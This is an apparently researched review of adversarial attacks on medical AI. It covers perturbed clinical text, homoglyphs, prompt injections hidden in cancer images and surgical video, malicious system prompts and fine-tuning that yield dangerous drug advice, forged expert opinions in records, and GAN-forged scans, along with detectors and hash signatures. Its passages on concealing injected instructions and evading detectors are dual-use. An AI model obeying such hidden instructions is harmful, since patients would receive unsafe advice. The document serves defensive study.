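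In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) tested versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that marked the names of diseases or chemicals in research articles. They took synonyms from a medical vocabulary database, and their software changed the medical terms in each sentence without searching for the most damaging changes. The table shows one version's F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

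| Change to medical terms | Diseases | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | 0.894 |
| Synonym | 0.345 | 0.741 |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 0.360 | 0.578 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 0.467 | 0.728 |

Some of the damage from swapping in synonyms may come from real changes in meaning, because the software also accepted terms that were related but not synonymous. In the published example, "warfarin", a blood thinner, becomes "potassium warfarin", one salt of the drug. Most doctors would understand the sentence, but the two terms are not interchangeable on a prescription.

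Much of the loss was easy to repair. After further training on sentences with synonyms, the same model's score on altered disease names rose from 0.345 to 0.808, while its score on unaltered text fell only from 0.828 to 0.805. But when Araujo and colleagues trained the chemical model on swapped letters, its score on them fell from 0.728 to 0.638, so their conclusion that training on altered text significantly improves robustness is too broad.

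A true synonym can still look out of place. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of "wherefore", which means "why" but was far more common centuries ago. Changing many words also gives a reader more chances to notice something odd. In *BBAEG* (2021), an attack on classifiers of biomedical text changed 20 to 25% of the words and lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by only 10 to 20%.

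Using another language model to check whether an edit preserves meaning is quicker than asking clinicians. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) did this for 68 kinds of edit to everyday text. The judge model rated the meaning as unchanged in every pair of original and edited texts where only the layout differed, but in just 74% of pairs with typing errors, synonyms and similar changes to words. It also gave low scores to texts with changed characters, even though a person would still read the same message, so its scores are a poor guide to what a human reader would see.

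For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages to sound more hesitant or more expressive, and in other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four language models and 36 medical students answered three questions about each case, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The models' answers changed more between versions than the students' did. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the students could not spot the edit by comparing them.

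Even here, the meaning may have changed. A patient who is unsure about a symptom gives the doctor less information, and many diseases are more common in one sex, although the researchers left out obvious cases such as prostate cancer. But the students' steadier answers are better evidence that the clinical content was preserved than a match in a synonym database.

### Misspelled words in discharge summaries

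*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) describes an attack on a neural network that read real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and ranked the 50 most common billing codes. The white-box attack used the gradient to pick a word, tried every misspelling a typist might plausibly make, kept the one that most harmed the network's predictions, and then moved on to another word. The table shows the average number of correct codes among the network's top five.

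| Misspelled words | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The summaries averaged about 1,400 words, so 30 misspellings affect roughly 2% of the text. Raja and Tuwani treat the random column as a stand-in for ordinary typing errors. The column probably exaggerates the effect of such errors, because the words were chosen at random but the software still searched for the most damaging way to misspell each one.

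Much of the damage came from how the network handled rare words. Before training, the researchers replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single marker for "unknown". A misspelled word usually became "unknown" too, so the attack in effect deleted it from the network's input, though people could still read it. In one summary, misspelling "tracheostomy" and a few other words reduced the number of correct codes in the top five from four to one.

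Most of these changes preserve the meaning better than a doubtful synonym does, since a billing clerk could easily read "tacheostomy", but they are also visible. In another published example, the misspellings are concentrated in the list of the patient's past illnesses, where a reader might well notice them but would probably blame a hurried doctor. Raja and Tuwani did not test how readers respond.

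Small spelling changes can be harmful because a single letter can turn one medical term into another, such as "ileum" (part of the gut) into "ilium" (part of the hip). *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) includes abbreviations among its types of noise. Abbreviations can be ambiguous. For example, "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

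Older results on misspelling attacks are less relevant to modern language models. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) used a program to guess the intended words before passing the text to a BERT classifier. Under an attack that swapped two letters, accuracy was 88.3% with this program, compared with 69.2% when the classifier was instead trained on misspelled text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many large language models still performed well when almost every word had its letters shuffled. Neither study used clinical notes, but a modern language model is unlikely to fail to recognize "tracheostomy" because of one missing letter.

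Averages can hide changes to individual answers, however, and an attacker targeting one patient needs to change only one answer. When Tran swapped easily confused words in a set of school science questions, about fifty of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy hardly moved because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Letters that only look the same

Two characters can look identical but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Data interference* (2025) calls such characters homoglyphs. Replacing one with the other is the closest text comes to invisible noise in a scan, because even a reader comparing both versions side by side would see no difference.

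Older models can be sensitive to character replacements. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20%, or about 60 characters per text, let 41% escape, and replacing more made no difference.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular large language models can recognise look-alike characters, but that they miss some, including a version of the digit 7. Neither experiment involved patients' records. In a clinical note, a digit may be part of a dose, so a model that misread it could take in a different dose from the one the doctor sees.

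Ordinary software can reveal look-alike letters. A search for "warfarin" will not normally find the word if one of its letters is Cyrillic, and a simple rule can flag any word that mixes two alphabets. Unicode normalisation merges characters that the standard treats as equivalent. Some forms of it merge the two codes for the "µ" in "µg", which is useful in a drug chart, but none will turn a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Anyone who retypes or dictates the note will unknowingly remove the look-alikes.

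### Instructions inside medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept both images and text. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides, and tried to make each model describe the organ as healthy. They put an instruction to do so either in the message that accompanied the image or in the image itself. A doctor judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

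| Model | Missed, no attack | Missed, with attack | Answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

The study counts 594 attacks in all, although the answers behind these four rates add up to 509.

Clusmann and colleagues hid the text by making it very small or by writing it in dark grey on near-black, with the two shades 17 steps apart on a scale of 0 to 255. They describe both versions as "not obvious to human observers" but report no test with readers. Someone who turned up the brightness could probably read the grey text.

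Text that is faint enough for people to overlook may also be too faint for the model to read. With low-contrast text, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions, compared with 35% with no attack, so the hidden instruction apparently had no effect. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33%, about twice its normal rate. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, hidden text was about as harmful as obvious text. The cancers were easy to see, so a radiologist who opened the image would probably have found them regardless of the model's output.

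The models in that study date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests, run in February 2026 on 100 surgical video clips. The researchers added a false status line, styled as the output of other software, and asked the models questions such as whether there was any bleeding.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Text in the first frame only | Text in every frame |
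|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant than its predecessor but still far from reliable. The single-frame results are striking because the text was on screen for only a twenty-fifth of a second in nearly all the clips. A surgeon might see a flicker but could hardly read the text.

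Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as a readout from surgical equipment. On ten clips that showed bleeding, the disguised text reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the conspicuous text. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 100% to 93%. The researchers conclude that having a person watch the screen is not a sufficient safeguard, but they did not show the disguised text to surgeons, who would be looking at the bleeding itself anyway.

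### When the attacker controls the system

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that leave the patient's record unchanged. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III and asked language models about vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. In one attack, they inserted a harmful instruction into the standing prompt that a supplier adds to each question. In the other, they paired 1,000 of the notes with harmful answers and used them for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They tested both attacks on the remaining 200 notes. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave each kind of advice.

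| Advice | Normal | Altered prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Take a dangerous pair of drugs | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Have an MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Only someone who runs or supplies the system could alter its standing prompt, such as the maker of a chatbot that staff have started using without the hospital's permission. Checking the patient's notes for tampering would not detect the change, because the notes are genuine. A model that follows its standing prompt is working as its designers intended, so the results with altered prompts mainly show how much a hospital has to trust its supplier.

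General tests of medical knowledge would not reliably expose the fine-tuned models either. Yang and colleagues found that clean and harmful versions of GPT-4o scored similarly on three sets of questions. The clearest exception was the version that recommended the dangerous drugs, which scored 61.2% on one set, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied an attacker who adds text the patient never sees to the patient's message on its way to a chatbot. Against three small commercial models, 102 of 108 attacks produced unsafe advice. In October 2025 the researchers tried to make stronger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four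 of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the attack, none of the 15 conversations produced that advice. Five attempts per model is a tiny sample, but the results show that a year or so of progress had not solved the problem.

### False opinions in the patient's record

An attacker who can only add text to what a model reads has less power than one who controls the system. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents 9,697 medical test cases, 1,226 of which contain attacks. Some attacks place harmful text in the user's question, and others place it in a document the model consults, such as a fake update to a treatment guideline. Across 13 models with public weights, attacks in documents led to a larger share of moderately harmful answers, as opposed to severely harmful ones, than attacks in questions did.

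The overall rates in *MPIB* need careful interpretation. Another language model graded the answers, and about 27% of its grades for attacked cases were unusable because they did not follow the required format. Lee, Jang and Choi count all of these cases as unsafe in their main results, but they also calculate the rates without them.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added a passage to the end of patient records in 591 questions from American medical licensing exams. Each passage argued for a wrong answer chosen at random. They tested two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, both alone and in teams of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding. They counted only cases that the system had answered correctly without the attack.

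| System | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents, one agent or a team depending on difficulty | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents, specialists who discuss until they agree | 21.7% | no figure given |

Discussion among the agents gave little protection because they all read the same altered record. In an MDAgents team using Llama, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the unaltered records and almost two thirds of the altered ones.

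Only two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model an instruction. The other six were written to persuade it, for example by attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts. Sakib and colleagues count all eight as prompt injection, but a false expert opinion is closer to forged evidence and could also mislead a human doctor. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* warns that a single misleading phrase can produce a confident wrong answer.

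Persuasion was also harder to stop. The best existing defences blocked both kinds of instruction in MDAgents, but the fake expert opinion still worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Any clinician who opens the record can read the fake opinion, so it goes unnoticed only if nobody reads that far or if the reader mistakes it for a colleague's note.

Some researchers doubt that tests like these resemble real practice. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used situations a clinician might plausibly meet. Studies most often failed because they involved deliberate deception, as the cancer-image study by Clusmann and colleagues did. This is a sensible objection to a test of everyday reliability, but a weak one to a test of security, which is meant to check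 whether deception works.

The models could often recognise the false passages when asked directly. Sakib and colleagues took records where a model had followed the passage and asked the same model to check that passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage in 84 to 89% of these cases. The researchers built a defence on this finding:

1. A language model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as a temperature or a test result, and judgements, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation.
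2. If any judgement supports the system's answer, a model checks every judgement against the findings alone.
3. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

This reduced the success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered records. But the check treats the recorded findings as true, so a forged laboratory result would probably be harder for it to detect than a forged opinion.

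## Whether clinicians and software notice the changes

The best evidence on what radiologists notice comes from forged findings. Zhou and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Their GAN added cancerous-looking tissue to normal mammograms and removed it from mammograms that showed cancer. They gave the altered mammograms to a cancer-detection model they had trained and to five radiologists who were breast-imaging specialists.

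The model had classified 363 of the original images correctly, and it reversed its classification on the forged versions of 251 of them (69.1%). It did so for 42 of the 44 images from which a cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 to which one was added. The new classifications were wrong for the patients, but many may have been correct for the altered images, because an image with a convincing tumour painted into it does look like cancer.

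The radiologists did not make diagnoses. They saw one image at a time, could not go back, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution. The test then had four more parts:

1. They judged another 100 real images without being told that all were real.
2. They judged 436 images, half of them forged.
3. They trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its forged version and the difference between the two, with no explanation.
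4. They judged 440 new images, again half forged.

The table shows how often each reader was right.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | All-real set | Real, before training | Forged, before training | Real, after training | Forged, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 89% | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 2 (13) | 60% | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 3 (12) | 92% | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
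| 4 (7) | 60% | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 (under 1) | 53% | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

Readers spotted 29% to 71% of the forgeries, but these figures should be read alongside those for real images. Before training, Reader 5 spotted 44% of the forgeries and failed to accept 39% of the real images, which is little better than guessing. Reader 4 was much more reliable, despite having fewer years of experience than three of the others.

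Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the more experienced readers with little or no downside. Only Reader 3's results clearly support this. After training, Reader 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the forgeries but accepted 16 points fewer of the real images, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious of all images. Readers 1 and 4 caught about as many forgeries as before, and Reader 5 got worse.

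### Resolution and artefacts

Two of the readers also judged smaller versions of the images, 1,024 by 832 pixels instead of 1,728 by 1,408. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy was higher on the smaller images and conclude that high-resolution forgeries are harder to spot. Reader 1's results fit that conclusion, since this reader caught 61% of the small forgeries and 29% of the large ones. But Reader 2 caught 31% of the small forgeries and 51% of the large ones. Reader 2's overall accuracy was higher on the smaller images only because this reader correctly judged more of the real images to be real.

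An earlier study by Becker and colleagues, summarised in Health Imaging's *AI alters images to fool radiologists*, found the opposite pattern. They also used GANs to add or remove suspicious features in mammograms, and asked three radiologists to rate how likely each image was to have been altered. None of the radiologists could pick out the altered images at 256 by 256 pixels, but all three could at 512 by 408, largely because the GAN had left visible artefacts.

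The images in Becker's study were all smaller than those in Zhou's, so the two results don't really conflict. Readers probably notice the generator's mistakes, and the number of mistakes at a given image size depends on the generator. Neither study used full-size mammograms, which in Zhou's collection measured up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels. A newer generator could make fewer mistakes at any of these sizes.

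Clinicians can notice that an image has been altered without being able to tell what it originally showed. Radiologists in Becker's study could tell when the larger images had been altered, but they scored only 0.37 for detecting cancer in the altered versions, compared with 0.80 in the originals.

### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

Forging an X-ray no longer requires training a special network. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists X-rays made by ChatGPT, mixed with an equal number of real ones. At first the radiologists thought they were rating image quality and making diagnoses. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists mentioned AI-generated images. The abstract reprinted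 in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* gives the count as seven of 17.

This is the closest any of these studies came to ordinary work, in which nobody expects a forgery. Half of the images were fake, and ten of the 17 specialists did not remark on it before they were told. Once they knew, they classified an average of 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar figure from another study.

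Tordjman says the fakes often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs. A generator that invents a whole body from a description has many chances to make such mistakes. It has fewer if it starts from a real X-ray, which is what someone forging a finding would do.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of generating fake chest X-rays. They took the findings from 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Two commercial image generators produced an X-ray to match each report, once from the text alone and once from the text plus a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists judged the images one at a time, mixed with real X-rays of the same diseases. They identified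 56.1% of the text-only fakes and 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray, and mistook 7.6% of the real images for fakes.

Those error rates would make visual inspection a poor way to detect forgeries. If forgers altered 10 of a hospital's 100,000 chest X-rays in this way, readers with the same error rates would flag three or four of the forgeries and about 7,600 genuine images. In practice radiologists would flag far fewer of both, since they wouldn't be looking for fakes and would see them much less often than readers did in the experiment, where 80% of the images were synthetic.

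When a reader had missed a fake built on a real X-ray, Wang and colleagues then showed it to the same reader beside a real X-ray of the disease. Readers picked out the fake 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison helped even though the real image came from a different patient. A radiologist with the patient's own earlier X-ray could make a better comparison by checking whether the ribs and the outline of the heart still match.

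Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have clinical notes, previous diagnoses and earlier scans, any of which could reveal that an image belongs to someone else. The reader studies left these out, so they probably underestimate how often a radiologist would catch a crude swap. It is less clear whether these records would help expose a small forged tumour, because a new tumour is the kind of change radiologists expect to find between two scans.

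### How visible is faint noise?

None of these results measures whether radiologists can see an adversarial perturbation spread thinly over a scan. *CT-GAN* (2019) doesn't either, because it had three radiologists read lung scans in which tumours had been added or removed. A radiologist may miss a forged tumour because it looks like a real one, whereas added noise goes unnoticed only if it is too faint to see or resembles the scanner's usual noise.

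Tests of whether people notice the noise have mostly been small or indirect. For *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), the first authors compared a sample of altered images with the originals by eye, using noise budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) used an independent pathologist, who labelled 20 tissue images and their altered versions without knowing the original labels. That design tests whether the noise changes a diagnosis. A pathologist could see the noise clearly and still give the same label, as the cardiologists did when Chen and colleagues showed them altered heart tracings.

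*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey with a more suitable design, though not in medicine. People saw photographs of birds one at a time and decided whether each had been altered. The alterations were limited to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on the 255-step scale, and each person had first seen an unaltered example and a heavily altered one. The same test with radiologists, real scans and adjustable display windows would come much closer to settling whether clinicians notice such changes.

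A radiologist may also catch the attack without seeing the noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that noise could be easier for an expert to catch than a forged finding, because noise leaves the medical content of the image unchanged and the model's wrong answer conflicts with it. For example, the software might report no tumour when the radiologist can see one. This protection exists only where someone reads the scan independently, and even then the radiologist may attribute the conflict to an ordinary software error.

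### Software trained to detect perturbations

The simplest way for software to detect the noise is to attack a large set of images and train a second network to tell the attacked ones from the clean ones. In their follow-up study, Joel and colleagues trained five such detectors for each kind of cancer image. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on a mix of clean images and images altered by projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by at most 0.004, or about one grey level.

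| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

Software can easily detect some changes that a radiologist might not see. Joel and colleagues suggest that attacked medical images are easier to detect than attacked everyday photographs. Inside a neural network, the attacked medical images form a group almost completely separate from the clean ones.

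Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Joel and colleagues reply that smaller perturbations also do less damage. This is true but only partly reassuring, because a perturbation budget of 0.001 had already made the CT model wrong more often than right in their earlier experiment. Training the detector on fainter noise helped it find faint noise, but when the training noise was too faint, the detector could not learn to distinguish altered images from clean ones.

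The detectors were also tested on only three attacks, all of which use the model's gradient in much the same way. A detector trained on one of them may do much worse against an attack that works differently, such as one that redraws the whole image.

Attacks seem to be harder to detect in patient records than in images. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's answer. Even an attack that alters only a few entries tends to shift these contributions. A network trained on them distinguished attacked records from genuine ones with 77% accuracy on MIMIC-III and 81% on a Chinese dataset, while their best detector for chest X-rays was 100% accurate. If the network was equally accurate on attacked and genuine MIMIC-III records, it would wrongly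 flag almost a quarter of the genuine ones, far too many for staff to investigate.

### Adding noise to find noise

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method that needs no second network. It is meant for directed attacks, which push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, such as "healthy" for a scan that shows disease. It works in four steps:

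1. The model reads the scan and produces a score.
2. The software adds faint random noise to the scan, and the model reads it again.
3. The software repeats this eight times and takes the median, in case one sample of noise has an unusual effect.
4. If the score has moved by more than a threshold, the software flags the scan.

The threshold comes from clean images:

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

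Here *t* is the set of changes in score that random noise causes in clean images, and std is their standard deviation. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 95% of clean images stay within the threshold. The idea is that random noise disrupts the precise pattern an attack depends on but has little effect on the real content of the scan.

The researchers tested four attacks on three networks, using chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. On average, the detection method caught 94.8% of the attacked images and flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for one network on retinal photographs altered by the fast gradient sign attack.

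These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer and images the model got wrong before any attack. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm. With both included, the detection rate for one chest X-ray model was 86.1%.

A more serious limitation is that each attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. Many of the altered images were therefore probably just past the model's cutoff, where a small disturbance can change the answer back. Images altered to go well beyond the cutoff might be harder to detect.

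The method also relies on the scores of deep networks changing much more abruptly around an attacked image than around a clean one. It could hardly tell attacked scans from clean ones on the hypothetical linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.02, where the attack moved the total from −1.5 to +0.5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per pixel typically shifts that total by only 0.02 × 0.03 × √10,000 = 0.06, whether or not anyone has attacked the scan.

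False alarms are manageable if responding to them takes little work. At a hospital whose model processes 500 scans a day, a 3% false alarm rate means 15 false alarms a day. The hospital could ignore the model's output on those scans and have a radiologist read them as usual, whereas investigating each one as a possible crime would be unreasonable.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

All of these figures come from attacks designed to fool the diagnostic model alone. An attacker who also knows the detector can look for a change that fools both. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska accept that attackers can evade a separately trained detector. They argue that their own method resists such attacks because a perturbation that survives random noise is hard to design, but they did not test this.

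Attacks on heart tracings show that an adversarial perturbation can still work after the signal is altered. Han and colleagues' perturbation worked after random noise was added, and Chen and colleagues' worked after simulated ECG filtering. These results may not apply to scans.

Tests that give the attacker full knowledge of a detector measure the worst case, and detectors may do better in a hospital. An intruder there may not know which detector is running, or whether there is one at all. An outsider who gets into the network for a few hours has little chance to experiment, and each failed attempt could raise an alarm.

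Secrecy protects a hospital better against a stranger than against a regular user of the system. A clinic that submits hundreds of claims a year, for example, could learn what prompts a query by tracking which claims the insurer queries. If many hospitals use the same commercial detector, someone could also obtain a copy and practise on it elsewhere.

### Checking a file's fingerprint

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed storing a hash of each image at capture. Just before the model reads the file, the software computes the hash again and checks that the two match. This avoids the contest between attacker and detector because the software doesn't have to judge whether an image looks suspicious.

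A toy version shows the principle. Take four neighbouring pixels with grey levels 120, 121, 119 and 118. Multiply each by its position, add up the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

- The original gives 1×120 + 2×121 + 3×119 + 4×118 = 1,191, which leaves a remainder of 27.
- If an attacker raises the third pixel from 119 to 120, the sum becomes 1,194 and the remainder is 30.

The codes differ, so the software rejects the file, although no radiologist could see the change. This toy code is easy to cheat, because lowering the first pixel by 3 brings the remainder back to 27. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 prevent this. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, and changing one pixel changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.

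An attacker who can alter the scan may also be able to replace the stored hash with one that matches the altered file. A digital signature makes this swap detectable. The scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues reported that most imaging devices did not support DICOM's digital signatures, and signatures still do not seem to be routine. In 2026, RSNA listed signatures attached at capture among recommended solutions, and Wang and colleagues called for signatures, hash checks and logs of image transfers.

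One practical obstacle is that hospitals change files for good reasons. Lossy compression, resizing and cropping alter the pixels, and removing a patient's name alters the header. Wang and colleagues, for example, exported their X-rays as JPG files and cropped them to squares, which would have changed every hash. Software could sign the pixels separately from the header, so that removing a name would not raise an alarm. Each program that changes the pixels would have to check the old signature and then add its own. The hospital would then have to trust every such program, and an intruder who controlled one of them could sign altered images.

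A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash was made, so it offers an insurer little protection against a clinic that owns the camera and can alter the picture beforehand. The check is strongest against an outsider who alters scans in storage or on the network, because those files have already been signed.

### What would expose an altered laboratory value

There is less evidence on altered records than on altered images. The studies of swapped codes and missing values reported no tests with human readers, but a hospital's routine checks give some idea of which changes would go undetected.

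A doctor is less likely to repeat a test when an altered result hides an illness than when it falsely suggests one. Suppose a patient's potassium is 6.8 mmol/L, high enough to endanger the heart, and an intruder changes it to 4.6 in the electronic health record after the laboratory has released it. The normal result gives the doctor little reason to repeat the test. If the intruder had instead changed a true 4.6 to 6.8, the doctor might well repeat the test before treating the patient, because damaged blood cells in a sample often cause falsely high readings.

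But the ward may learn the true result by telephone. Laboratories commonly call the people caring for a patient when a result is dangerously abnormal, and a nurse who has just heard "6.8" would notice 4.6 on the screen. An intruder who hides a moderately abnormal value, such as 5.6, is less likely to be caught this way.

A patient's earlier results may not expose an altered potassium value. The laboratory's automatic comparison with the previous result runs before the alteration, on the true value, so someone has to notice the change by looking at the series. A fall from 6.1 yesterday to 4.6 today might seem odd in an untreated patient, but in one who had received treatment to lower potassium, it would look as if the treatment had worked.

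An audit log records who opened or changed an entry, so somebody who examines the log can find the edit. But the log will show a nurse's name if the intruder used that nurse's password, and it may show nothing if the intruder changed the database directly. Software could instead compare the number in the health record with the one in the laboratory's own system. This would detect even a change of 0.1, unless the intruder had altered both copies.

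The patient's condition can also contradict the record, since a very high potassium level can change the heart tracing. Small changes to the record, such as the 0.03 shift in creatinine described earlier, create no such contradiction, and a slightly different repeat result would look like ordinary variation.

Timing also matters, because a model may process a new result within minutes, while the next blood test may be a day away. A repeat test the next day could expose a false result in time to prevent harm from a slow treatment decision, but too late for an urgent warning. An insurer has even fewer checks, because it never sees the patient and has only the number the clinic sent unless it asks the laboratory directly.

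## Whether an attacker can reach the data and fool a model in use

An unnoticed change matters only if someone can make it before the model reads the data. Four kinds of attacker have very different access.

| Attacker | What they could alter | What they would have to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Scans and records in storage or on the network, after breaking in | Firewalls, passwords and any encryption, then the problem of finding the right patient in time |
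| Insider, such as a technologist or administrator | Whatever their job lets them open | Limits on their account, access logs and colleagues |
| Supplier of software or AI | The model, the steps that prepare its input, and its output, possibly at many hospitals | Contracts, audits and the hospital's own tests |
| Clinic or patient who submits the data | The original photograph, scan or form | Any checks that the insurer or hospital makes on arrival |

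An outsider often starts by deceiving an employee. According to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*, most successful threats exploit human behaviour. An outsider who tricks a technologist into giving up a password gets the technologist's access, but not their knowledge of which patients are due for scans and when. A radiologist may also read a scan within minutes, so the outsider would probably need software that alters it automatically.

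A supplier can change the model or its answers directly, so it has the most power and the least need for a perturbation. Anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems may gain the same power. Hardner (2026) reports that an executive at Rad AI, which sells cloud-based reporting software, considers newer products safer because their makers designed them to meet current security standards. The company's software complies with SOC 2 Type II, an independent audit of how well a supplier protects data over time, but the audit does not test whether a model resists adversarial perturbations.

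A clinic that sends its own images to an insurer doesn't have to break in to alter them. Patients sometimes have similar access, since they may carry scans between hospitals on a disc. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warns hospitals never to load such discs without a rigorous check, because they can carry malicious software. A virus scanner would not flag a disc that holds only a perturbed scan, because the disc contains no malicious software.

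### Forged tumours in lung scans

The fullest study of tampering in a hospital is *CT-GAN*, which Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues published in 2019. Their software cuts a small block out of a CT scan, blanks the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one network on large lung nodules to fill the gap with a tumour, and another on tiny harmless nodules to fill it with healthy-looking lung. Both were trained on scans from a free public collection of 888, and each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

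Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered some of them. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans, removed every nodule from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. They also tested software that had won a public lung-cancer competition in 2017. The figures in the table are numbers of patients.

| Reader | Called cancer after a tumour was added (of 30) | Called healthy after removal (of 30) | Real cancers found (of 10) |
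|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 | 9 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 | 10 |
| Software | 30 | 26 | 10 |

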